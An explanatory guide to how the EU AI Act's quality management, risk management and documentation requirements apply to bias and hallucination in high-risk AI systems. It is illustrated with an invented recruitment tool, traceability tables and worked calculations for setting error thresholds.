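# Quality management for bias and hallucination in high-risk AI under EU law

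## What does EU law require of high-risk AI, and where do bias and hallucination come in?

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules take effect in stages until August 2028. The Act sorts AI by the harm that a given use could do. It bans a handful of practices, such as social scoring, and puts few or no duties on most other software. High-risk AI systems fall between these two groups. Companies may sell and use them in the EU only if the systems meet requirements on data, testing, documentation, human oversight and accuracy.

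In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which postponed the high-risk rules and reworded several articles. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an unofficial marked-up copy by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows the new wording within the original articles. The authoritative text is in the Official Journal.

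### How a system becomes high-risk

Under Article 6 of the Act, an AI system can be classed as high-risk in two ways. The first is through product safety law. Annex I lists EU laws on particular kinds of product, including the two regulations on medical devices. An AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of one, and that law requires an outside body to assess the product before sale. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview for the public, gives AI in robot-assisted surgery as an example. The Omnibus narrowed the meaning of "safety component" to exclude software that serves only convenience, user assistance or efficiency, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

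The other route depends on what people will use the system for. Annex III lists eight areas:

- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education and vocational training
- employment and the management of workers
- access to essential private and public services
- law enforcement
- migration, asylum and border control
- justice and democratic processes

Only specific uses within each area are high-risk, such as sorting CVs, scoring exams, or assessing the creditworthiness of loan applicants.

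A provider can exempt an Annex III system from high-risk classification if the system does only minor work related to a decision. Article 6(3) allows this for narrow procedural tasks, improving work that a person has already finished, spotting patterns in past decisions, and preparatory tasks. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give the example of a tool that drafts job descriptions. If a recruiter has already set the tasks and qualifications, the tool is exempt. If it also compares candidates' CVs with the description and recommends who is suitable, it is high-risk. Providers make this assessment themselves, but they must document it and register the system. A system is never exempt if it profiles people, meaning that it automatically processes personal data to evaluate someone's characteristics, such as performance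 at work.

These guidelines are not final. Article 6(5) gave the Commission until 2 February 2026 to issue them, but it did not publish the draft until 19 May. According to Secure Privacy (2026), a compliance software vendor, the consultation ran until 23 July and the Commission promised a final version by the end of the year. It does not appear to have been published by early December. Even the final version will not be binding, because only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. The draft is still the best available guide to how regulators will read Article 6.

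### Providers, deployers and an invented example

The Act divides most of its duties between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. A deployer is an organisation that uses the system in its work. A provider outside the EU is covered if it sells there, and in some cases if only the system's output is used there.

The following example and its figures are invented. A software company builds a recruitment tool on a large language model licensed from another firm, and sells the tool to an employer that receives 20,000 CVs a year. The tool reads each CV, scores the applicant's suitability for the job and writes a short summary. A recruiter looks at the score and summary and decides whom to interview. The software company is the provider and the employer is the deployer. The firm that licenses out the language model is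 not the provider of the recruitment tool, but it must agree in writing with the software company on the information and technical access the software company needs to comply.

These roles can shift. If the employer set up a general chatbot to rank applicants instead of using the specialist tool, and this turned a system that was not high-risk into one that is, the employer would take on the provider's duties under Article 25. The chatbot's supplier could still be responsible too. In the draft guidelines, the European Commission takes the view that excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service is not enough if the supplier's marketing promotes those uses.

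The recruitment tool is high-risk because Annex III covers systems meant to analyse and filter job applications and to evaluate candidates. Its classification depends on its purpose, whether or not a recruiter is involved. The European Commission treats human oversight as a legal requirement for high-risk systems, so adding a person does not remove the tool from the category. The tool also doesn't have to make the final choice. It is high-risk if its output appreciably influences which candidates advance, as a suitability score does.

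None of the exemptions applies. Scoring an applicant involves judging them, so it is neither a narrow procedural task nor a merely preparatory one. The tool also uses personal data to evaluate people's likely performance at work, which is profiling, and profiling alone rules out an exemption.

It is less obvious whether the summary is also high-risk. Under the draft guidelines, the Commission assesses components that together shape a decision about a person as one system, even if each might have been exempt alone. This leaves a provider little room to argue that the summariser is a separate tool that only saves the recruiter some reading. The guidelines do leave room for software that displays an unaltered employment history, but a summary selects and rewords, and the recruiter reads it beside the score. On this reading, the requirements for high-risk systems apply to the summary as well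 as the score, which matters a good deal for hallucination.

### What the Act requires of the system and its provider

Articles 9 to 15 contain the requirements for the system itself:

- Article 9 (risk management): the provider must identify the foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them to an acceptable level, and test the system against measures and thresholds fixed beforehand.
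- Article 10 (data): the data used to train, validate and test the system must be relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible, and the provider must examine them for bias.
- Article 11 (technical documentation): before release the provider must compile a file showing how the system meets the requirements, and must then keep it up to date.
- Article 12 (logs): the system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life.
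- Article 13 (information): the system must come with instructions that tell the deployer what it is for, how accurate it is and where it may go wrong.
- Article 14 (human oversight): the people in charge of the system must be able to understand its limits, overrule its output and stop it.
- Article 15 (accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity): the system must reach an appropriate level of all three and perform consistently throughout its life.

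Most of these requirements describe a state the system has to be in, and keeping it there takes organisation. Someone has to decide which tests to run on the recruitment tool, rerun them when the software changes, and have the authority to hold back a release that fails. Article 17 therefore requires the provider to have a quality management system, meaning written policies, procedures and instructions for making sure that its products comply with the law. Risk management under Article 9 is part of it, as are the procedures for testing and for handling data.

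### When the rules apply

The requirements do not apply yet. They take effect on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in the products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. The original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027.

In the recitals of the Omnibus, the European Union attributed the delay to the late arrival of technical standards and guidance, and to the slow creation of national authorities to supervise the rules. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC in May 2023 to produce the standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline and an extended one of August 2025. One standard, on quality management for AI providers, came out in October 2026, when the rest were still in development. Providers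 can comply without such standards, but they then have to work out for themselves what the Act's general wording requires.

Under Article 111(2), the high-risk rules apply to a system sold before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A provider that lawfully supplied even one copy before that date may keep supplying the same type and model after it, as long as the design stays the same. The draft guidelines still give the cut-off as 2 August 2026, a date the Omnibus has since replaced.

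So if the software company first sold its recruitment tool in October 2027 and never redesigned it, the tool could stay outside the requirements indefinitely. This rule may help makers of products based on language models less than makers of machines that are finished when they leave the factory, because companies tend to replace the language model every so often, and a replacement could well count as a significant change. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the systems are never redesigned.

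### Two kinds of fault

Bias here means a systematic difference in how a system treats different groups of people or performs for them. The recruitment tool would be biased if it consistently gave women lower scores than men with equivalent qualifications and experience. A few odd scores would not show bias, since any system makes mistakes.

A hallucination is output stated as fact that is false or unsupported by the source it should be based on. If an applicant's CV lists a bachelor's degree in engineering and the tool's summary says she has a master's, that is a hallucination. It would be one even if she had a master's and left it off her CV, because the tool had no basis for the statement. This error favors the applicant, but an invented two-year gap in her employment could keep her from getting an interview.

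An older scoring system can be biased but can hardly hallucinate. A conventional credit-scoring model turns a fixed set of inputs, such as income and missed payments, into a number. The number may be wrong, and wrong more often for one group than another, particularly if the model learned from unfair past decisions. But it is an estimate and doesn't describe events in the borrower's life. A language model builds a text piece by piece, each time choosing a likely continuation of the text so far, which may not be true. For example, many engineers have a master's degree, so a sentence that mentions one reads naturally whether or not the CV supports it.

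Systems that generate text can also be biased, and bias and hallucination may combine. If a recruitment tool invented employment gaps more often for applicants with foreign names, its overall hallucination rate could look acceptable even though most of the harm fell on one group.

### What the Act says about each

The Act deals with bias by name. Article 3, which contains its definitions, has no entry for the word, but Article 10 requires providers to examine their data for biases that could affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take measures to detect, prevent and mitigate them. Article 4a even permits the use of sensitive personal data for this under strict conditions. Article 15 adds a rule for systems that go on learning after release, whose biased output might otherwise become the material for their next round of learning. (The "automation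 bias" in Article 14 is something else, a person's tendency to rely too much on a machine.)

Those duties fit some systems better than others. Article 10 is mainly about data sets, and the company behind the recruitment tool may never see the data used to train the language model it licenses. The company does control its own test data, which it can use to look for differences between groups.

Hallucination gets no such treatment. The word does not appear in Articles 1 to 20 of the amended Act, which contain the definitions, the high-risk requirements and the provider's main duties, or in recital 37 of the Omnibus, which lists the risks peculiar to AI, including bias, unpredictable behaviour and poor accuracy. A provider therefore has to address hallucination under more general rules.

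Article 9 is the strongest legal basis for requiring providers to address hallucination. Providers must deal with known and reasonably foreseeable risks to fundamental rights, and invented facts are a foreseeable problem for anyone who builds on a language model today. With 20,000 CVs a year, one faulty summary in a hundred would affect 200 applicants. Once the provider has identified the risk, Article 9 requires it to reduce that risk through design as far as is technically feasible, control what it cannot eliminate, and test the system against limits set in advance.

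Article 15 is a less certain basis. It requires an appropriate level of accuracy, and the provider must state in the instructions what that level is and how it was measured. But Article 3 does not define accuracy either, so the provider largely chooses the measure. The software company could report how often its scores agree with those of experienced recruiters, which is a real measure of accuracy but would not detect invented degrees. The better reading is that such a figure is not enough, because Article 9 also requires testing that the system performs consistently for its intended purpose, and writing summaries is half of what this tool is for.

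The provider also has duties towards the user. Under Article 13, the instructions must describe known circumstances that could reduce accuracy or put fundamental rights at risk, so a provider that knows its summaries sometimes contain invented details has to tell the employer. Article 14 requires a design that helps the recruiter stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust automated output too much. This matters for written output because a fluent summary with one false line gives the recruiter no reason to open the CV, whereas an odd score may prompt a second look.

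## What must a documented quality management system contain?

Article 17(1) requires the quality management system to cover at least thirteen elements, listed as points (a) to (m). The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 17*, the European Commission's online edition of the text as of 27 July 2026, shows that the Digital Omnibus changed only the article's paragraph on smaller firms, not this list.

Article 17 does not mention bias or hallucination, but its opening sentence requires a quality management system that ensures compliance with the whole Act, including the duties to examine data for bias and control foreseeable risks. A provider that wrote procedures for all thirteen elements without addressing either fault would not meet this requirement. In practice, both faults belong in nearly all of the elements.

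A guide for providers from the Spanish supervisor AESIA (2025) goes through the elements one by one. It grew out of Spain's regulatory sandbox, where companies try out compliance together with the authorities. The guide is not binding and predates the Omnibus, but most of it still applies because the Omnibus did not change the list of elements.

### What EN 18286 adds

CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* presents EN 18286:2026, the only AI Act standard published so far, as a clearer way for companies to show compliance, particularly with Article 17. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates its adoption to 12 July 2026 and its entry into force to 14 October. The standard's legal effect depends on citation in the EU's Official Journal.

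EVS (2026), the Estonian standards body, sells the final text for about €32 and publishes only a short statement of its scope for free. The best public source for its contents is CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), the draft released for public comment in October 2025. The free sample of the same draft from the Slovenian body SIST (2026) contains only the table of contents and part of the introduction.

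The scope that EVS publishes for the final version is aimed primarily at providers of high-risk systems, while the draft's covered any organisation that provides AI systems. The clause numbers have probably changed too, so a provider working from the draft should check each clause against the final text.

The draft defines quality as the "set of characteristics of an object that fulfils regulatory requirements". ISO 9001, the general international standard for quality management, also includes customers' expectations in its definition. An employer might be very pleased with the recruitment tool if it saved reading time and favoured applicants similar to its current staff. But if the tool scored women lower than equally qualified men, it would be of poor quality under the draft, because the law protects the applicants, who are not the customers.

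The draft has two main parts. Clauses 4 to 7 and clause 10 cover the organisation's compliance strategy, documents, management, staff and reviews. Clauses 8 and 9 cover each AI system from first idea to retirement, including design, testing, data, suppliers, changes and monitoring. The law firm CMS's *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation* traces this structure to EU product safety law, which requires each product to conform.

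The word "hallucination" does not appear in the draft, and "bias" appears only in an annex and the bibliography, which refer to a separate standard still in preparation. So the standard can require a provider to write a test procedure with limits, but the provider has to work out what to test.

### Strategy and responsibility: points (a), (e), (l) and (m)

Point (a) requires a strategy for regulatory compliance. For the recruitment tool, this could be a few pages that name the conformity assessment procedure and explain how the software company manages changes. Since the Act has no specific rule on hallucination, the strategy should state that the company treats it as a foreseeable risk under Article 9 and as a matter of accuracy under Article 15. For bias, it should cover the data under Article 10 and the tool's results under Article 9.

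The section on changes matters most for products built on another company's language model. AESIA advises providers to distinguish substantial, non-substantial and predefined changes, and to put every change through the same kinds of quality control as the whole system. The software company's strategy should therefore treat a new version of the language model as a change that triggers the bias and hallucination tests, even if the company has not changed its own code.

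Under point (e), the provider lists the technical standards it applies and explains how it meets any requirement they don't cover. AESIA suggests a table with the article in one column and the standard in the other. Most of the European standards are unfinished, so for now much of the second column would contain the provider's own methods. CEN-CENELEC's draft requires the provider to justify these methods and back them with objective evidence. The software company, for example, would have to explain why comparing summaries with CVs is a sound test for hallucination and how many comparisons are enough.

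Point (l) covers resources, including security of supply. The software company needs reviewers who can read CVs in every language the tool accepts, and it depends on a supplier that might alter or withdraw the language model. The draft requires the company to set written criteria for choosing suppliers, monitor their performance and check what they deliver. The company would benefit from a contract that gives it notice of model changes and the right to stay on the old version until testing is complete.

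Point (m) requires an accountability framework that sets out who is responsible for what. AESIA gives a model table that assigns the compliance strategy to a lawyer, testing to a quality assurance or security testing team, and incident reporting to a quality manager. AESIA also recommends that providers of any size keep testers separate from designers and developers. The draft also requires one specific role to oversee risk management and the approval of safeguards. The provider can outsource tasks but remains responsible for them.

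The framework should also name the person who can stop a release because of bias or hallucination. Otherwise, the person who promised the customer a delivery date may end up deciding whether to release a system that failed a test.

### Design and testing: points (b), (c) and (d)

Point (b) covers the techniques for designing the system and checking the design, and point (c) covers those for development and quality control. Point (d) requires procedures for examining, testing and validating the system before, during and after development, and the provider must specify how often it carries them out. A small provider could put all three in one design and testing manual.

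The first step under the draft standard is to turn the law into requirements for the particular system. These must be complete, unambiguous, verifiable and consistent with one another. For example, a tester can check the requirement "A summary must not state a degree, licence or job that is absent from the CV", but "Summaries must be accurate" would fail because two testers could disagree about what it means.

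Conflicts are harder to avoid. Shorter summaries give the tool fewer opportunities to invent something but leave out more. The manual should therefore set separate requirements for invention and omission, and have the testers report both.

Test plans must contain "numerical limits, ranges or other suitable and verifiable measures" for accepting the results, and they must describe the test conditions so that someone else can repeat the test. The draft also distinguishes verification, which confirms that the system meets its written requirements, from validation, which also confirms that those requirements are adequate for the system's purpose. If every qualification in the summaries is correct, but the tool leaves out nursing licences because nobody wrote a requirement about them, it would pass verification but fail validation, at least for an employer that hires nurses.

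The provider must complete validation before the system goes on the market, and again for later modifications, even those that are not substantial. It should also consider consulting people whose rights are at stake. In its recruitment example, the draft calls consulting workers and their representatives "essential" for identifying which effects to investigate. Applicants' experience could, for instance, lead testers to examine career breaks, which a company might otherwise overlook.

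AESIA gives a useful minimum for the record of each test:

- the versions of the data and the model
- the expected results and the actual ones
- whether the system passed
- how serious the problem is, if it failed
- for a repeat test, a reference to the earlier failure and the solution applied

The guide groups testing under cybersecurity, accuracy and robustness, so neither bias nor hallucination has its own heading there. A provider using it as a template needs to add both. For a language model, the record should also include the model's settings and the written instructions given to it, since either can change the output even when the model stays the same.

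### Data: point (f)

Point (f) requires procedures for everything the provider does with data before release, from collection and labelling to storage and retention. A data management procedure, with a description of each data set, is the natural way to document this. AESIA advises providers to specify the responsibilities, tools, evidence and review criteria for these processes.

On bias, the procedure should set out where the test CVs come from, which groups they represent and who labelled them. Labels need particular care because, if the software company used an employer's past hiring decisions as the correct answers, a tool that repeated any prejudice in those decisions would appear accurate. Testing for differences between groups may also require sensitive personal data, which the Act allows only under strict conditions.

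Hallucination tests need a different kind of label. Someone has to list the qualifications, jobs and dates in each test CV so that testers can compare the summary with the list. An error in the list can make a correct summary look false or a made-up detail look true, so the procedure should have a second person check a sample of the lists.

AESIA's summary of the Act states that data "will be error-free", which is stricter than Article 10's requirement that data be as free of errors as possible. A provider that copied the phrase into its procedure would be committing to a standard it could not meet.

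### Risk: point (g)

Point (g) makes the Article 9 risk management system part of the quality system. The risk management system's central document is a risk file, which lists each hazard, the harm it could cause, the safeguards and the remaining risk. CEN-CENELEC's draft does not prescribe its own risk management method and refers providers to prEN 18228, a separate standard in preparation.

The risk file should list bias and hallucination as separate hazards, because a safeguard against one may do nothing about the other. Hiding applicants' names from the tool could reduce some bias but would not stop it from inventing a degree. The file should also list the two hazards in combination, where summaries are wrong more often for one group.

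AESIA calculates risk as probability multiplied by impact, which works best where the provider can put a number on the harm. For fundamental rights, the draft standard has the provider consider how many people are affected, whether the harm can be undone, and whether it falls on children or others at particular risk. Severity need not be a number. This approach suits discrimination better, because multiplying probability by impact for one applicant at a time could make a small loss of opportunity for each of several thousand women look minor.

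### Life after release: points (h), (i) and (j)

These points require a monitoring system, a procedure for reporting serious incidents, and arrangements for communicating with authorities, customers and others. To meet them, the provider would write a monitoring plan, an incident procedure and a contact list. AESIA recommends specifying the channel, format and person responsible for each type of communication.

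The monitoring plan must define what counts as a fault. Under CEN-CENELEC's draft, this could be a single event, a number of events over a period, or a gradual shift in performance. If the system invents a degree for an applicant, that single case shows a hallucination, but the rejection of one woman is almost no evidence of bias. The plan therefore needs individual reports to detect hallucinations and figures collected over time to detect bias.

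### Records: point (k)

Point (k) requires systems for keeping all relevant documents and information. The provider sets out in its record-keeping procedure what it stores, where and for how long, and who may change it. The draft standard requires version control and a link between each version of an AI system and its documents. It also recommends linking each system version to the version of the underlying model and the data sets.

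Suppose an applicant complains in March about a summary written in January, and the company replaced the language model in February. The company may not be able to find out what happened unless it kept the summary and recorded which model wrote it. Under Article 18, the provider must keep its quality system documentation, and the technical documentation for each AI system, for ten years after that system goes on the market.

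### One quality system, one file for each AI system

The quality system describes how a company works, whereas the technical documentation under Article 11 describes one AI system. If the software company also sold a tool that scores video interviews, it would still need only one quality system but two technical files.

CEN-CENELEC's draft explicitly separates the quality system's documentation from the technical documentation. The quality system's documentation must be written for auditors and be common to all the AI systems that the quality system covers. The technical documentation must contain detailed information about each AI system. A rule that testers compare at least 1,000 summaries with the original CVs before every release thus belongs in the quality system, and the report on version 3.2 belongs in the technical documentation.

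Annex IV lists what the technical file must contain. The file starts with a general description of the system, its purpose and its versions, followed by an account of how the provider built the system and what data it used. It must also include descriptions of the risk management system and of changes made over time, a list of the standards applied, the EU declaration of conformity and the plan for monitoring after release.

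Several items directly concern bias. The provider must describe the metrics it used to measure accuracy, robustness and potentially discriminatory impacts, and include test reports dated and signed by the people responsible. It must also give the degree of accuracy for the specific groups on which the system is meant to be used, not only an overall figure.

Annex IV requires information on foreseeable unintended outcomes and limitations in performance, though it doesn't mention hallucination. Invented qualifications fall under both requirements, so the file for the recruitment tool should report how often they occur, alongside the accuracy of the scores.

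### Tracing two hazards through the system

An auditor will want to follow a risk from the file to the test and its result. CMS recommends a document that maps each system's requirements to the Act and links them to the test evidence. A traceability table with one row per hazard can do this. Two such rows for the recruitment tool are shown below as columns for readability. All details and figures are invented.

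| Field | Hazard 1 | Hazard 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Summary invents or omits a qualification | Women are shortlisted less often |
| Possible harm | Recruiter turns down a suitable applicant or interviews one on a false basis | Women lose interviews to men with equivalent qualifications |
| Safeguard | Tool links each qualification in the summary to a line of the CV | Tool hides names, photographs and stated gender before scoring |
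| Measure | Share of summaries with an invented qualification, and share that omit one the job requires | Women's shortlisting rate divided by men's, for applicants with equivalent qualifications |
| Threshold | At most 5 in 1,000 with an invention and 10 in 1,000 with an omission | At least 0.90 |
| Test procedure | Before each release, two reviewers compare 1,000 summaries with the CVs, and a third settles disagreements | Before each release, the tool scores 1,000 women and 1,000 men, and testers apply the employer's usual cut-off |
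| Responsible person | Head of testing | Head of testing |
| Record | Signed report with model and data versions, every faulty summary, and error rates for women and men | Signed report with model and data versions, all scores, and both shortlisting rates |
| Trigger for review | New language model or instructions, or two confirmed complaints in a month | New language model, new type of job, or a quarterly ratio below 0.90 at the employer |

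If the tool puts 300 of the 1,000 men and 264 of the 1,000 women above the cut-off, the ratio is 264 divided by 300, or 0.88, which is below the threshold. The head of testing records a failure, and the release cannot go ahead as it stands. Because the company fixed the threshold beforehand, nobody can argue afterwards that 0.88 is close enough.

A system can pass the test and still harm people. With 20,000 CVs a year, an error rate of 5 in 1,000 would give 100 applicants a summary with an invented qualification. The table shows the choice to accept that rate, and someone has to justify it in the risk file.

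The software company can't fully test for the second hazard on its own. It can measure the scores, but the recruiter decides whom to interview and may add or offset bias, so the company needs figures from the employer to learn what happens in practice. Where a provider can't monitor a system without the deployer, the draft standard requires the provider to include suitable monitoring requirements in the instructions for use if they are necessary to reduce risk.

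### Why an ISO certificate is not enough

Many companies already hold a certificate for ISO 9001, and some hold one for ISO/IEC 42001, a standard from 2023 for managing AI within an organisation. Both are useful preparation, but neither covers everything in Article 17. Naderi, Shahzad and Tirelli (2026), in *EN 18286*, a webinar for the British standards body BSI, compared the two with the article's demands:

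| Article 17 requires | ISO 9001 | ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance strategy, including conformity assessment | No equivalent | No equivalent |
| Design and testing of each AI system | General rules for making products | Rules for processes, with optional controls |
| Data management | No equivalent | Optional controls |
| Monitoring after release | No equivalent | Review of the organisation's performance |
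| Serious incident reporting | No equivalent | No equivalent |
| Communication with authorities | No equivalent | No equivalent |

BSI sells certification, so it has a commercial interest in finding gaps, but the draft of EN 18286 also indicates gaps. Its tables of corresponding clauses list no counterpart in either ISO standard for the compliance strategy. The ISO 9001 table also lists none for the clause on operation and control, which covers changes, monitoring and incidents.

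The deeper problem is that an ISO/IEC 42001 audit examines how an organisation manages AI, whereas Article 17 requires a quality system that ensures each high-risk product complies with the Act. The software company could earn its certificate with a sensible AI policy, trained staff and regular reviews while the current version of its tool invented degrees too often.

ISO/IEC 42001 also lets an organisation choose its controls, or specific safeguards, from a list. Smith, in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, notes that a standard written to support the Act may not leave such choices to the provider. Smith also reports that in May 2024 the European Commission's AI Office did not consider the ISO standard completely in line with the Act. A European edition has since appeared, which EVS lists as EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026. The "EN" prefix marks it as a European standard, but a harmonised standard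 must also respond to a request from the Commission.

A company with either certificate does not have to start again. Naderi and colleagues rate the overlap between ISO/IEC 42001 and EN 18286 as high for management, planning, staffing and review. The software company could keep those parts and add the compliance strategy, the tests for each system, the technical file, and the procedures for monitoring and incidents.

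### Small firms, medical devices and banks

Under Article 17(2), the provider implements the thirteen elements in proportion to its size. The Omnibus added a reference to small and medium-sized enterprises, start-ups and small mid-caps (companies that have just outgrown the small and medium-sized category). The same paragraph requires every provider to keep the rigour and level of protection needed for compliance. A firm of five people could put everything in one handbook and give several roles to one person, but its size would not justify tolerating more invented degrees.

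AESIA suggests that in a small firm the manager of the AI system could run both data management and risk management. It also advises firms of any size to separate testers from developers, which is awkward for a firm with two engineers. Such a firm might have an outsider run the final tests. AESIA also quotes recital 146 of the Act, which provides for a simplified quality management system for microenterprises and for Commission guidelines on which elements they can simplify. Smith notes that the draft standard contains no special rules for small firms, although its drafters tried to avoid demands that would not suit them.

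EU device law already requires medical device makers to have a quality system, and they commonly follow the ISO 13485 standard. Article 17(3) of the AI Act lets them add the Act's elements to that system. In guidance that predates the Omnibus, the Finnish medicines agency Fimea explains that Article 11(2) requires a single technical file for each product, with the information needed under both laws.

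The existing system is unlikely to cover everything the AI Act requires. According to Fimea, risk management under the Act also covers risks to fundamental rights and biases in data. A company whose software drafts reports on X-rays would probably already have a procedure for errors that endanger patients, such as reporting a fracture that doesn't exist. It might also have to compare error rates between groups of patients and set a limit on the difference.

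Banks and other financial institutions get a broader concession under Article 17(4). If they are subject to EU financial rules on internal governance, complying with those rules counts as having most of the quality system in place. The exceptions are risk management (point (g)), monitoring after release (point (h)) and serious incident reporting (point (i)). A bank that builds its own credit-scoring system must therefore still have all three.

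The concession depends on who the provider is, so a software firm that sells credit-scoring systems to banks, and is not itself a financial institution under those rules, needs all thirteen elements. The concession also covers only Article 17, so the bank's system must still meet the requirements on data, accuracy and technical documentation. The bank may not need a separate accountability framework for AI, but it must test whether its credit scores are less accurate for some groups of borrowers.

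## How much bias or error may a system have?

The AI Act sets no numerical limit on bias or error. For example, it does not specify what share of a recruitment tool's summaries may be wrong, or how far women's scores may fall below men's. Under Article 9, the provider must work out limits for its own system and be able to justify them.

### What Article 9 requires

The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 9*, describes risk management as a process that continues throughout the system's life. It has four steps:

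1. Identify and analyse the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights when people use the system as intended.
2. Estimate and evaluate the risks of intended use and of foreseeable misuse, such as a recruiter rejecting applicants on the summary alone.
3. Evaluate any further risks that appear in monitoring data after release.
4. Adopt appropriate and targeted measures against the risks identified in the first step.

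The article covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. For example, an employer's decision to interview nobody over fifty would be unlawful for other reasons, but the software company could hardly prevent it through design.

Design changes come before other controls, and before information or training for deployers. A company that knows how to fix a fault therefore cannot just warn about it in the instructions.

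The remaining, or residual, risk must be "judged to be acceptable". The article does not define "acceptable" or specify who judges, so in practice the provider decides. Because the judgement applies to each hazard as well as to the system as a whole, a low hallucination rate cannot make up for biased scores.

The provider must also test the system before release against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its purpose. A metric is the thing measured, such as the share of summaries with an invented qualification. A probabilistic threshold turns the judgement about acceptable risk into a testable limit on how often a fault may occur. Such a limit makes sense for language models because no test can show that they will never fail.

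### When may a provider stop reducing risk?

The Commission's 2021 proposal would have required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible". Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act*, called this unworkable because a provider can always add another safeguard. They pointed to medical devices, where the Commission had interpreted the same phrase to exclude economic considerations. The bodies that certify devices complained that nobody knew when risks had been reduced enough, and some consultants told manufacturers to keep their cost calculations in a separate document.

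The two scholars preferred a test of reasonableness, as in negligence law. It weighs the likelihood and severity of harm against the cost of a precaution and its effect on the product's usefulness. They suggested giving safety more weight, so that a provider could omit a safeguard only if its burden was grossly disproportionate to the risk.

The final Act replaced "possible" with "technically feasible", a phrase from the European Parliament's version, but dropped Parliament's requirement that risks be "reasonably" judged acceptable. It also dropped a reference to involving experts and outside stakeholders.

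This leaves it unclear how much cost matters. Suppose an automatic check cost two cents a summary, or €400 a year for 20,000 summaries, and removed two thirds of the errors. (These figures, and those below for the recruitment tool, are invented.) The company would struggle to justify omitting it, however the law is read. Ten further checks might remove a handful of errors at many times the price. A strict reading would require them because they are technically feasible, but a reasonableness test might not. The reasonableness test is more workable, but a provider that relies on it should put the cost calculation in the risk file, where an auditor can see it.

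### What the draft standard says about fundamental rights

CEN-CENELEC is drafting a standard, prEN 18228, to support Article 9. The text may still change, because the public enquiry in Germany ran until 11 November 2026, according to the German edition of the draft, DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026).

The May draft of CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". A company could comply fully and still have to decide for itself how much bias or error is acceptable.

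The method comes from product safety and, like AESIA's, combines the probability and severity of harm. But ordinary product safety is mainly about injury and damage to property, whereas the draft covers fundamental rights as well as health and safety. Damage to property counts only when it can affect health, safety or fundamental rights. The draft also excludes risks to the organisation itself, so the software company must assess what an applicant could lose, not its own risk of a lawsuit or a lost customer.

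An annex deals with differences in how the law protects fundamental rights and with setting criteria for interference with them. It is informative, meaning that it offers guidance but no binding requirements, so it gives little support for the hardest part of the job.

It is harder to set limits for bias and error than for physical harm. The designer of a saw guard can consult accident records, and everyone agrees that losing a finger is serious. But job applicants rarely find out that a summary was wrong, so few complain, and there is no agreed scale for the loss of a fair chance at an interview. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) also considered it difficult to write precise standards for discrimination and other nonphysical harms. Almada and Petit, in *The EU AI Act*, warn that the Act may not sufficiently protect either product safety or fundamental rights because it combines the two.

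### Deriving a threshold

The provider should start by naming the harm and the person who bears it. Here, an error in a summary leads a recruiter to reject a suitable applicant. (An invented master's degree may also harm someone else, who loses an interview to the person credited with it. The calculation below leaves this out and so understates the harm.)

The next step is to estimate how often an error leads to a wrongful rejection. If the tool writes 20,000 summaries a year and 3% contain an error, 600 are faulty. If recruiters catch half of these, 300 remain. If one in ten of those changes a decision to a rejection, recruiters wrongly reject 30 people a year.

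The provider also has to judge how serious the harm is. If one in five interviewed applicants gets the job, about six of the 30 lost a job and the others lost a fair chance of one. The harm is greater if an applicant has few other openings, or if several employers use the same tool and it makes the same mistake each time.

The company can set an error limit by running the calculation backwards. Suppose it can justify at most five wrongful rejections a year. Five rejections correspond to 50 uncaught errors and 100 faulty summaries, so the tool may make errors in at most 0.5% of summaries.

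This exposes a problem in the company's traceability table, which allows 5 summaries in 1,000 with an invented qualification and another 10 in 1,000 with an omission. If both kinds of error affect decisions equally often, the two limits together permit up to 15 wrongful rejections. The company would have to tighten the limits or defend the higher number.

No formula produces the figure of five. The company could compare the tool with recruiters who read the CVs themselves, with competing products, and with what further safeguards would achieve. In *Three Pathways for Standardisation and Ethical Disclosure by Default*, Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2024) discuss an international technical report that suggests AI should perform no worse than the people it replaces. They point out that this is a weak limit, since companies often introduce AI because it outperforms people, and the report leaves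 open whether speed or accuracy should count.

The test must allow for chance. If the pass mark is five faulty summaries in a sample of 1,000, a tool with a true error rate of 8 in 1,000 would still pass about one time in five. To be 95% confident that the true error rate is below 5 in 1,000, testers could accept at most one faulty summary in that sample. With a larger sample, they could accept a somewhat higher error rate in the test.

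Finally, the company should record its reasons in the risk file, including where each figure came from, who chose the limit, which alternatives they rejected and what would make them reconsider. If "recruiters catch half" is a guess, the company should label it as a guess.

### How the assumptions change the answer

The table varies the assumptions for the same 20,000 summaries.

| Summaries with an error | Errors that recruiters catch | Uncaught errors that cause a rejection | Wrongful rejections a year |
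|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 50% | 10% | 30 |
| 1% | 50% | 10% | 10 |
| 3% | 80% | 10% | 12 |
| 3% | 20% | 10% | 48 |
| 3% | 50% | 5% | 15 |
| 3% | 50% | 20% | 60 |
| 3% | 80% | 5% | 6 |
| 3% | 20% | 20% | 96 |

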